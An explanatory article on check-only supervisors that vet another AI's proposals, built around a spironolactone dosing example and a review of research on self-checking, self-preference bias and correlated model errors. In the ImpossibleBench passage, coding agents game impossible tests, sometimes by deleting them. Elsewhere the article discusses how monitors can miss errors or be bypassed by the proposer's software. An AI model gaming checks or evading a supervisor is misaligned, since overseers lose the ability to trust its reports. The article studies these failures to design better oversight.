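# AI supervisors that check another AI's proposals but never make their own

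## What a check-only supervisor is

A check-only supervisor is an AI system, or an ordinary piece of software, that rules on another AI's proposed answers, decisions or actions but cannot rewrite them or propose its own. The AI that drafts them is called the proposer. The supervisor examines each proposal before it takes effect, then approves it, stops it, returns it with a reason, or routes it to a named person or team for a decision.

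Developers pair an AI agent with a supervisor because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and they take far more actions than people can review. Coding agents write software, test it and declare it ready for release. In medicine, ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research, is funding work on a heart-care agent that can change prescriptions and a separate supervisory agent to monitor and control it (*Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)*, 2026).

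### One proposal from start to finish

Take a 71-year-old woman who has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. She takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The drug blocks the receptor for the hormone aldosterone, which helps a failing heart, but it also makes the body hold on to potassium, and too much potassium in the blood can cause a fatal heart rhythm. (The patient, her results and the hospital's rule are assumptions. The published thresholds are real.)

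The proposer, an AI that reviews heart failure medication, drafts an increase to 50 mg. It gives three grounds: the patient is still breathless, she has had no side effects, and her potassium was 4.6 mmol/L at a clinic visit five weeks ago. The draft is reasonable. Guideline Central's (2026) summary of the European Society of Cardiology's new guideline gives 50 mg as the target dose and recommends raising doses of heart failure drugs at least every one to two weeks, guided by symptoms, vital signs and laboratory findings. *Practical Implementation of Steroidal and Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists* (Michos, Ambrosy and Fonarow, 2026) likewise describes a step from 25 to 50 mg for patients who tolerate the lower dose and need more.

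The supervisor queries the laboratory system rather than relying on the 4.6 in the draft. It finds a newer result of 5.8 mmol/L, from a sample an urgent care clinic took two days ago.

None of the British or American guidance supports raising the dose at that level, but it differs on what to do instead. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, asks prescribers to check kidney function and electrolytes one to two weeks after every dose increase and to follow local guidelines once potassium passes 5.5. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises lowering the dose if potassium is between 5.5 and 6, and stopping the drug and asking a specialist if it is above 6. The American guidance, in Guideline Central's *ACC AHA Heart Failure Guidelines 2022 Update* (2022), is stricter and recommends stopping the drug if doctors cannot keep potassium below 5.5.

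So the increase is plainly wrong, but the right replacement is open to argument. The design suits cases like this because finding one disqualifying fact is a much narrower job than choosing a treatment. The supervisor can give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What happens to the proposal | When it would fit this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system carries it out | The newest potassium result really is 4.6 and her kidney function is steady |
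| Stop | Nothing happens and the matter closes | The draft rests on another patient's records |
| Return with a reason | The proposer receives the objection and may draft again | The draft cites no potassium result at all |
| Route | A named person or team decides | Potassium is 5.8, so even her present dose is in doubt |

Routing is the right choice here because a bare stop would leave her on 25 mg, and even that dose is in question with her potassium at 5.8. The supervisor holds the proposal and sends it to the heart failure pharmacist. In a short note, it reports that her potassium was 5.8 two days ago, that the draft relies on a reading of 4.6 from five weeks ago, and that the hospital's rule bars any dose increase when potassium is above 5.0. It does not suggest another dose. The pharmacist orders a repeat test, since a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high reading, and pauses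 the drug until the result is back.

A supervisor does not have to be a language model. A few lines of ordinary code could have caught this error. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe a supervisor that consists mostly of fixed rules. It governs clinical coordination, such as placing a patient in a nursing facility, and its verdicts (APPROVE, VETO, REVISE and ESCALATE) match the four in the table almost exactly. So far they have run it only on old hospital records, and they do not claim that it benefits patients.

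### Four designs that resemble it

Check-only supervision is most similar to self-checking, in which the same model reviews its own output, usually with its earlier work still in view. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, gives the example of Self-Refine, in which the model generates an answer, critiques it and revises it in place. Applied to the spironolactone draft, such a review would reread the summary, find a potassium of 4.6, compare it with the limit and pass the proposal. The reasoning would be fine, but the review would miss the newer result because it never reached the model and rereading the summary would not retrieve it.

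A critic that rewrites the answer fails at a later step. It may well find the 5.8, but it then replaces "50 mg" with "12.5 mg" and sends that on. This saves a round trip and will often be correct, but nobody has checked the new dose. If her kidney function has also collapsed, she should not be taking the drug at all, and the only component meant to catch such errors is now the one that wrote the dose. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) makes this a principle for checking software written by an AI: "A verifier that repairs becomes a second builder and inherits the builder's incentives." When their verifier finds a fault, it returns a reproducible counterexample: the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee that the behaviour violates. In their example, a payment request times out, the customer's software tries again, and the system records two payments. The verifier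 reports this to the builder, which has to work out the repair itself.

In practice, returning a proposal for revision can be hard to distinguish from rewriting it. Wu and colleagues tune their system to prefer automated revision over blocking when the work is low-risk, and a revision order detailed enough to leave the proposer nothing to decide is effectively a rewrite.

In voting and debate, the participants who propose answers also help decide between them, so the two roles aren't separated. In a majority vote, a model produces several lines of reasoning and the most common answer wins. In a debate, several models argue for different answers. Macedo treats this as a richer form of splitting the maker from the checker, which has some merit, since a debater who looks up the potassium could change the result. But no single voter can halt anything, and five copies of a model that read the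 same stale summary would all vote for 50 mg. A supervisor can hold the dose with one documented objection, without needing a majority.

The oldest alternative is to have a person approve every step. A pharmacist can do things that a check-only supervisor cannot, such as phoning the patient or writing a different prescription, but reviewing every proposal takes a lot of time. Suppose the hospital's proposer drafts 10,000 medication changes, of which 300 contain a serious error (an assumed rate of 3%). At an assumed three minutes each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, most of it spent approving changes. Wu and colleagues add that human review depends on attention, often leaves no structured record of the reasons, and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests. With a check-only supervisor, the pharmacist still reviews cases, but only those that need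 a pharmacist.

### Where the division of labour comes from

Long before computers, bookkeepers separated the people who handle money from the people who record it. David Clark and David Wilson formalised this separation of duties for computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They divided a purchase into steps (authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice, authorising the payment) and assigned the steps to different people, so that no one person could pay for goods that never arrived. Under their rules, a checker who certifies a procedure for handling the data may not run it. They also recognised that employees could defeat the scheme by colluding.

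Banks apply the same idea to employees through the maker-checker rule, under which one employee enters a payment and a different one releases it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, made the segregation of duties a principle in its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). Its example of a conflict is one person responsible for both the trading desk and the back office that settles the trades. Nick Leeson ran both for Barings in Singapore, and the losses he hid there brought the bank down in 1995. Under the maker-checker rule, a checker may not approve her own entry. Banking software usually also lets her release or reject a payment but not edit it, because an edited payment has a new maker and needs a new checker. Banks worked out this argument decades before it was made against the rewriting critic.

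Independent verification and validation developed in missile and space programmes, where a software fault could destroy the vehicle. Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the need behind the specification. NASA opened a dedicated facility for this work in 1993, following reviews after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The standard reference, IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as Sion and April note. Together, these mean that the checkers must not have built the product, must not report to the managers who oversaw its development, and must not depend on those managers for their budget. DO-178C, the corresponding standard for aircraft software, requires more independence when a failure would have worse consequences.

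Run-time safety monitors, which check a machine while it operates, come from control engineering. Lui Sha described the best-known pattern, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the aircraft or plant because it performs best, although nobody can prove it is safe. A simple backup controller performs worse, but engineers can analyse it fully. They calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still return the system to safety. Decision logic leaves the complex controller in charge while the system is inside that region and switches to the backup before the system can leave it. The decision logic only chooses which controller's commands to use and never computes its own.

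Simplex is the closest engineering ancestor of the check-only supervisor. Its handover works because a proven fallback is always ready. Heart failure care has no such fallback. For the patient with a potassium of 5.8, leaving the dose alone is also a treatment decision, and possibly a bad one. A clinical supervisor therefore needs the power to route cases, and someone has to be there to receive them.

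The older traditions were also designed for different problems. Separation of duties guards against employees who might steal, independent verification against oversights by honest engineers, and Simplex against failures in a controller too complicated to prove safe. An AI proposer can present all of these problems together. Sion and April point to a producer that optimises against its own evaluator, and to a checker that may share the producer's failure modes. Two copies of one language model have had exactly the same training, which is not normally true of an accountant and a cashier.

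### What a designer has to settle

A supervisor can be independent of the proposer in its information, its underlying model or the control over when it runs, and it may have one kind of independence without the others. In the spironolactone case, the outcome depended on one query to the laboratory system. Had the supervisor taken the patient's history from the proposer's summary instead, it would have read 4.6 and approved, even if the two programs looked separate on a diagram.

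The designer must also decide what powers the supervisor has. A supervisor whose approval is required before the prescribing system can act has much more power than one that can only post a warning. The designer must also decide who may overrule a verdict, how much the supervisor may explain when it returns a proposal, and what happens when the supervisor is out of service. Systems that fail closed allow no action until the check is working again, which is safe for a dose increase but much less safe for an urgent dose reduction.

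The hardest of the three questions is how to tell whether the supervisor works. The most informative measures are the miss rate, which is the share of faulty proposals the supervisor approves, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound proposals it stops or routes. Overall accuracy is close to useless, because a supervisor that approved all 10,000 proposals would be right 97% of the time and still let through all 300 serious errors.

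False alarms also do harm. Michos and colleagues report that doctors already underuse spironolactone and related drugs, partly because they fear high potassium. They also cite a trial of 1,078 patients in which raising heart failure drugs quickly after a hospital admission cut the risk of death or readmission for heart failure within 180 days by about a third. A supervisor that held up every increase would have a miss rate of zero but would deny patients that benefit. Calculating the miss rate or the false alarm rate also requires knowing which 300 proposals are faulty, and no hospital knows this for its current patients.

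## Deciding whether self-checking is enough

Letting the proposer check its own work is cheaper than adding a supervisor, and it may be what most systems do today. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found a clear description of an independent validator in only 4. The review covers only public material, so some of the other developers may have a validator they have never written about. Shi and DiFranzo worry that the system that took an action may also write the explanation, validation and confidence statement that justify it.

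### The conflict of interest

The usual objection to self-checking is that it creates a conflict of interest. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers reward the proposer for finished work. The reward may be a training signal, or it may only be that the system stops and reports success once every check passes.
2. If the proposer also runs the check, it can reach "finished" either by doing good work or by passing bad work.
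3. Passing bad work is often easier, so training will favour it wherever nobody notices.
4. A checker that repairs a proposal ends up in the same position, because it then has to judge its own repair.

Whatever approves the work should therefore neither have written it nor gain from its approval. The rule that Sion and April call "verify, do not repair" covers the first requirement, because a supervisor that had written the 12.5 mg dose would have a stake in it.

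Splitting the system into a builder and a verifier doesn't remove the problem of incentives. Sion and April also require what they call incentive independence, which means that the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success. A verifier rewarded when the software passes has the same incentive as the builder, however separate the two programs are, while one rewarded for finding faults will tend to object to sound work.

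The argument is weakest at its first step. A deployed model that is no longer in training gets no reward when a dose increase goes through. It may still have habits from training, but experiments are needed to find out whether those include judging its own work leniently.

Accountants have a version of the argument for a separate checker that doesn't depend on rewards. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics lists self-interest and self-review as separate threats. A self-interest threat arises when an auditor owns shares in the client. A self-review threat arises when an auditor has to evaluate figures that rest on her own earlier judgment. Even if she has nothing to gain, she may fail to question what she already decided. The code bars audit firms from selling listed companies and other public interest entities any service that might create a self-review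 threat. So there is still a case for a separate checker even if it makes no sense to say that a model has interests.

### What "interest" can mean for a model

An "interest" could be a training incentive, as in the argument above. It could also be leniency, where a model judges a text more kindly because it wrote it. Or the model may not favour its own work at all and may just make the same mistake twice. Designers need to know which problem they have because the remedies differ. Changing the reward addresses a bad incentive, and a fresh context may reduce leniency. Catching a repeated mistake requires new information or a different kind of checker.

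The best evidence on training incentives comes from coding. Sion and April cite ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their written specifications, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents did pass, sometimes by deleting the tests.

Leniency is harder to pin down. Older studies found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that they prefer their own writing. Neither finding shows whether the model could have seen the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two possibilities by planting the same error in two places. When a user's message stated that 1 + 1 = 3, the model corrected it. When the same sentence appeared as the model's own reply, the model let it stand. Tsui defines the blind spot as

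blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's turn)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. For every 100 errors the models recovered from when a user made them, they recovered from roughly 35 when the errors were in their own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary instruction datasets, which contain almost no examples of writers stopping to correct themselves. Data generated by reasoning models contain many such examples, so the blind spot is probably smaller in current reasoning models.

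A less famous result in the same paper matters more for a supervisor. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then showed them to those models as if someone else had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. If those rates held for the heart failure proposer (an assumption, since the errors Tsui tested were in mathematics and factual answers), it would catch between 13 and 32 of its 300 serious errors when they were presented as someone else's. Tsui notes that the models may not have known enough to catch the rest.

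More thinking doesn't reliably help either. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared how models rated identical outputs with and without a sign that the outputs were their own. Models rated the outputs as more correct and less harmful when they appeared to be their own. The effect was stronger for poor actions than for good ones, which makes it harder for a checker to tell the two apart. It persisted in reasoning models, whatever their reasoning budget. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models made their answers worse by refining them.

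Models also favour their own answers to medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. They compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven, so a model wasn't counted as biased for ranking its own answer first if the others did too. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models who wrote each answer reduced this preference by only 0.09 places, so hiding authorship from a checker is close to useless as a safeguard.

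A supervisor decides whether one proposal is good enough, which is closer to scoring an answer than to ranking eight of them. The models didn't consistently favor their own answers when scoring them. On a five-point scale, four models scored their own answers 0.32 to 0.67 points higher than outside judges did, two scored them about the same, and two scored them lower, GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.75 points. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by physicians, so it isn't known whether the models' scores or the outside judges' were more accurate.

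Some apparent favouritism is probably guesswork. A model that gets a hard question wrong will also struggle to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and asking again. When they reran the experiments of four earlier papers this way, about half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own work. One small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 30% of its vote on average, and other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. Some favouritism remained, including a 23-point preference in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

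*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that judges favour their own outputs, and more strongly when they recognise them as their own. When the comparison included only outputs about equally familiar to the judge, there was still a clear preference in programming (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) but almost none in medical conversations (1.03).

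A model's leniency toward its own proposals seems too uncertain to justify the design alone, because its size varies by model, by task and by how researchers measure it. The more serious problem for a hospital is that a model checking its own work can repeat its original error, and checking in a fresh context only partly fixes this.

### Three ways a self-check fails

Sion and April describe three failures of self-checking, and only one of them involves an incentive.

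The check can become the target. Tests cover a small sample of what a program might have to do, so many more programs pass the tests than meet the specification. Once passing ends the job, nothing pushes the builder towards the correct programs in particular. Sion and April measure the damage as an evaluation gap:

evaluation gap = P(program passes the visible tests) − P(program passes hidden tests of the same specification)

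In a study of coding agents on large tasks, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones. Some of the programs had memorised the test inputs. In the heart failure case, suppose the self-check requires the draft to cite a potassium reading below the hospital's limit. A proposer under pressure to finish will learn to cite one, even if it is the five-week-old reading of 4.6.

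The proposer can also misread a rule the same way when it drafts and when it checks. Suppose the hospital's rule refers to "the latest clinic result" and the proposer takes this to exclude urgent care clinics. It drafts and checks the increase on that reading, so it ignores the 5.8 both times and the draft passes. This can happen without any reward, and more rounds of checking won't reveal the mistake.

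Finally, a proposer that checks its own work tests only for problems it thought of. It may understand every rule correctly and check potassium, kidney function and blood pressure, yet never ask whether another doctor has just prescribed trimethoprim, an antibiotic that also raises potassium. The draft may be right this time, but because the check doesn't cover trimethoprim, it won't catch the problem when a later patient is taking it.

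### An experiment with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested self-checking against separate verification on three small Python services. They wrote one themselves, which handled documents and payments. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service. Each came with ten written requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests, a larger set of hidden tests, and planted faults, 46 in all. Each fault was one small edit to the reference program that the visible tests missed and the hidden ones caught.

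The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the requirements and the visible tests. It wrote the program and its own tests, and revised them for up to five rounds. A verifier then wrote further tests in a fresh context that excluded the builder's conversation and tests. In the fullest version, the verifier first wrote tests from the requirements alone, then read the program and added more. The team ran everything five times per service and counted how many planted faults each set of tests detected.

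| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after the harness fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context, requirements only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, requirements and program together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
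| Same model, fresh context, requirements first and then program | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context, requirements first and then program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The same-model verifier did better than the builder's own tests on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). On equipment loans, both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

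Where the builder and verifier differed, the builder had usually written the code correctly but never tested it. For example, payment systems attach a key to each request so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder correctly tied this key to the user. A planted fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. In 10 chances to catch this fault or a similar one in the document listings, the builder's tests caught none and the verifier caught 6.

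Separate verifiers were also better than the builder at identifying unclear requirements. Sion and April had deliberately left some points in their specification open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder never flagged that question, while the verifier that worked from the requirements alone flagged it in 3 of 5 runs, and the one that read the requirements before the program flagged it in all 5.

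The verifier from another provider did no better than the builder. But the study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, so a second provider could still help. The result gives designers little evidence about whether different models share errors.

The results in the last two columns of the table are worse. If any failed test blocked a release, the best verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this was due to the team's own harness, the software that runs the tests, which called every test without its inputs. Tests that needed inputs crashed, and the harness recorded each crash as a failure of the program. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the team had counted as invalid. With those tests running properly, the best verifier still blocked 8 correct programs, and with only valid tests it blocked 2.

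Eight out of 15 would be intolerable in a clinic, and it happened even though only 0.7% of that verifier's tests were actually wrong. A program had to pass every test, so one bad test was enough to block it. The harness defect was discovered because the builder could reply. In one booking run, it replied that the tests had crashed because of missing arguments, and it left its program unchanged.

The experiment has two larger limits. First, all 15 of the builder's programs passed the hidden tests, so it is unknown whether the verifiers would have stopped a real mistake by this builder. The only failure the experiment could observe was tests omitting cases their author hadn't thought of. It found no gaming of the tests and no shared misreading. Second, the verifier had more resources than the builder. It used up to 126,000 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run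 and, after seeing the program, could study altered versions that its tests had failed to catch. A builder with the same number of tokens and the same feedback might have closed some of the gap. The result is good evidence for a second look from a fresh context, but not evidence that the builder had a conflict of interest.

### What self-checking does well

The extra tokens cost money, and in a clinic delay matters just as much. A model can check its own draft before returning it. A supervisor adds at least one more call and, when it flags a problem, another round or a wait for a pharmacist.

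The proposer also has context that a fresh checker lacks. Suppose the patient told the proposer in a chat yesterday that she has switched to a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes are mainly potassium chloride and can raise her potassium within days. A self-check that rereads the chat could catch the problem, but a supervisor that sees only the draft and the laboratory system would find a normal result from last week and approve. This weakens the case for a completely blank context, though a designer could give the supervisor the patient's messages and still withhold the proposer's reasoning.

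An AI can also use self-checking to decide when to ask for help. In Roy's (2026) *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, a clinical AI assesses its own uncertainty and hands doubtful decisions to a person. The design has four layers. The first measures how uncertain the prediction is, the second checks whether it fits the clinical context and can be explained, the third monitors for ethical problems and for the pursuit of a poor proxy for the real goal, and the fourth puts a human in command. This makes sensible use of information that only the model has, since an outside checker sees a finished draft, which may not show that the model considered two doses almost equally likely.

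Roy has so far published the architecture and its mathematics, but no tests in patients or on clinical records. Even if it tests well, the idea helps only when the model is unsure. The proposer would have been confident in the spironolactone draft, and reasonably so, because it had only the old reading of 4.6 to go on. Self-assessed uncertainty is therefore a good extra reason to route a case, but a lack of it doesn't justify approval.

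### Whether checking is easier than proposing

A separate supervisor is worth building only if it can judge proposals well. Designers often assume that judging a proposal is easier than making one, and sometimes it clearly is. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, because the rules fully determine whether a solution is correct.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models where there are no such rules. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred, and these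 should be the easy cases.

Other researchers agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and only at its highest reasoning effort. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model scored in that range.

A model could write these proposals on request, yet models released months later could barely tell which of them experts would prefer. The comparison isn't quite fair to the judging models, because writing a proposal is easy if it doesn't have to be good. The experts' preferences are also a shaky standard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and they had about six minutes for each proposal in the first round. One commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form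 a considered opinion.

Still, how the models failed should worry anyone designing a supervisor. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The spironolactone draft has the same surface appeal because it neatly answers the question of what to do for a breathless patient on a low dose.

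Checking is easier than proposing when the supervisor has a fact or a written rule to check against. For example, a supervisor can check whether the newest potassium is above 5.0, and Sion and April's verifiers had ten written requirements to work from. The question "Is this the best treatment for her?" is much closer to TASTE. A supervisor might answer it no better than the proposer, and using one would mainly add confidence, so those cases should go to a person.

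### When the proposer's own check will do

Self-checking is enough when someone will notice a wrong approval and can undo it before it does harm. An AI that drafts appointment letters can check its own wording if a receptionist reads each letter before posting it. Shi and DiFranzo similarly would concentrate oversight before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect people other than the user. A dose increase meets all of these conditions in some patients. The patient may take the higher dose for a week or more before the next blood test, and doses already taken can't be undone.

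Self-checking is also enough when a trial shows that a separate checker adds nothing important, as happened with the equipment-loan service. The trial has to use proposals whose errors are already known. The hospital should repeat it whenever the proposer changes, because a tie between self-checking and a separate checker with one model is weak evidence of a tie with the next.

For everything else, the choice depends on whether stopping more errors justifies the extra reviews and delays. Suppose self-checking catches 85% of the 300 serious medication errors and a separate supervisor catches 95%. Suppose also that the supervisor wrongly holds 2% of the 9,700 sound proposals, and self-checking holds none. These figures are all assumptions. The catch rates are close to those for Sion and April's software faults, but nobody has shown that they carry over to prescribing. Self-checking would miss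 45 serious errors and the supervisor would miss 15. The supervisor would therefore stop 30 more errors, but it would also cause 194 needless reviews, which would take a pharmacist just under ten hours at three minutes each, and make 194 patients wait longer for a correct dose.

For spironolactone, the supervisor is worth the pharmacist time it takes. It would still be worth it if it stopped only 3 more errors, at about three hours of pharmacist time for each. Spending that long on spelling mistakes in letters would be absurd. A hospital that buys the supervisor should still run the self-check first, though not count it as approval, because the supervisor can't miss an error that the proposer has already fixed.

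## Making the checker independent of the proposer

The estimate that a supervisor would miss 15 of the 300 serious errors assumed that it catches 95% of them, whatever they are. But those 300 are the mistakes the proposer made and failed to notice, not a random sample of possible mistakes, and a supervisor that resembles the proposer will tend to overlook the same ones.

### What a shared blind spot costs

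Suppose the proposer drafts N proposals and gets a share e of them seriously wrong, which makes N·e faulty proposals. A share c of these fall in a blind spot that both systems have. The supervisor approves all of them, so N·e·c errors get through. It could catch any of the other N·e·(1 − c), but it misses a share m of those too. Adding the two groups gives

undetected errors = N·e·[c + (1 − c)·m]

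For the heart failure proposer, N is 10,000 and e is 3%. The values of m (5%) and c below are also assumptions.

| Share of errors in the blind spot (c) | Missed inside it | Missed outside it | Total undetected | Real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 5% |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 72 | 24% |
| 50% | 150 | 7.5 | about 158 | 52.5% |

A hospital that tested its supervisor only on errors outside the blind spot would measure a miss rate of 5% in all three cases.

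Making the supervisor more careful barely helps. With c at 20%, a supervisor that never missed anything outside the blind spot would still approve 60 serious errors, down from 72. Adding a second supervisor with the same blind spot would only cut the total from 72 to about 61, even if its other misses were unrelated to the first one's.

If the supervisor shares all of the proposer's blind spots, the hospital is better off without it. It would stop no errors but would still hold up some sound proposals. If it wrongly held 194 of them, as in the earlier estimate, the error rate among the approved changes would rise from 3.00% to 3.06%.

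### What the two systems can share

"Independent" can refer to at least seven separate design choices. The failures in this table are invented, but each could let the wrong spironolactone dose through.

| What they share | How the error gets through | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The supervisor reads the proposer's case for 50 mg and finds it persuasive | Start a new session without the proposer's reasoning |
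| Model | Both take "latest clinic result" to exclude urgent care clinics | Use another model, or ordinary code |
| Training data | Both learned a potassium limit that has since changed | Give the supervisor the current rule in writing |
| Evidence source | Both read a summary that contains only the 4.6 | Let the supervisor query the laboratory system |
| Developer | One team misreads the hospital's rule and builds the mistake into both | Have a second team work from the original rule |
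| Control | The proposer's software calls the supervisor only for changes it considers risky | Make the prescribing system demand approval for every change |
| Reward | The vendor tunes the supervisor to keep approvals high | Score it on missed errors and false alarms |

Each remedy addresses only its own problem. Switching to another company's model won't update an old potassium result, and a direct connection to the laboratory doesn't help if the proposer can skip the supervisor.

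Sion and April adapt IEEE 1012's three kinds of independence to AI agents. Technical independence means the verifier starts with a fresh context and may run on a different model. Managerial independence means the software running the builder cannot start, configure or shut down the verifier. Financial independence becomes the independence of incentives described earlier.

Managerial independence is easy to lose by accident. If the supervisor runs only when the proposer's own software calls it, one bug in that software can bypass the check, however accurate the supervisor is. The adapted scheme also has a gap, because a supervisor could have all three kinds of independence and still get its potassium results from the same outdated feed as the proposer.

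### Separate systems still fail together

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safe by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from a single specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, and on a couple of inputs eight versions failed together.

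Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in a paper a year earlier that some inputs are harder than others, so competent programmers who never speak to each other still make mistakes on the same ones.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers probably train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. The rate reached 60% on some benchmarks, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture matched more often, which is a reason to mix vendors. But more accurate models also matched more often, so the overlap may grow as a hospital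 upgrades both of its systems.

Kohli's own experiment asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences: does the first imply the second, contradict it, or neither? The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To work out how much the nine opinions were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling, in which k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

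effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With a correlation of r = 0.391 between judges, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. The overlap in errors could be larger or smaller for prescriptions.

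Models can fail together even in mathematics, where answers are definite. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Statistical estimates based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted less than 3%. Chen also proves that pairwise failure data can't determine how often a whole group fails, so a designer who wants three or more checkers has to test them as a group. Seventeen is a small count, though, and the answer key may be wrong for a few of those problems.

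Mixing model families lowered error correlation only a little in Chen's smaller pool of 15 models. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families.

### Accuracy or diversity

The study closest to a supervisor's job is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, then counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. That rate depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

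P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from failing on the same cases.

Gorbett and colleagues read most of these judgments from the models' internal activations with a probe, a small trained classifier. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a designer would have gained much more by picking accurate models than by picking unrelated ones.

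This probably understates the value of diversity for a good supervisor. About half of the overlap came from chance, which suggests that the models typically accepted around a fifth of the false claims. Correlation matters more when errors are rarer. Assume that the proposer errs on 3% of cases, the supervisor overlooks the problem in 5%, and the correlations are the same as in the study. Out of 10,000 proposals, the formula gives 149 undetected errors at a correlation of 0.36 and 112 at 0.26. Changing model families would therefore stop another 37 serious errors, but the remaining 112 would still be far more than the 15 expected if the two systems failed independently.

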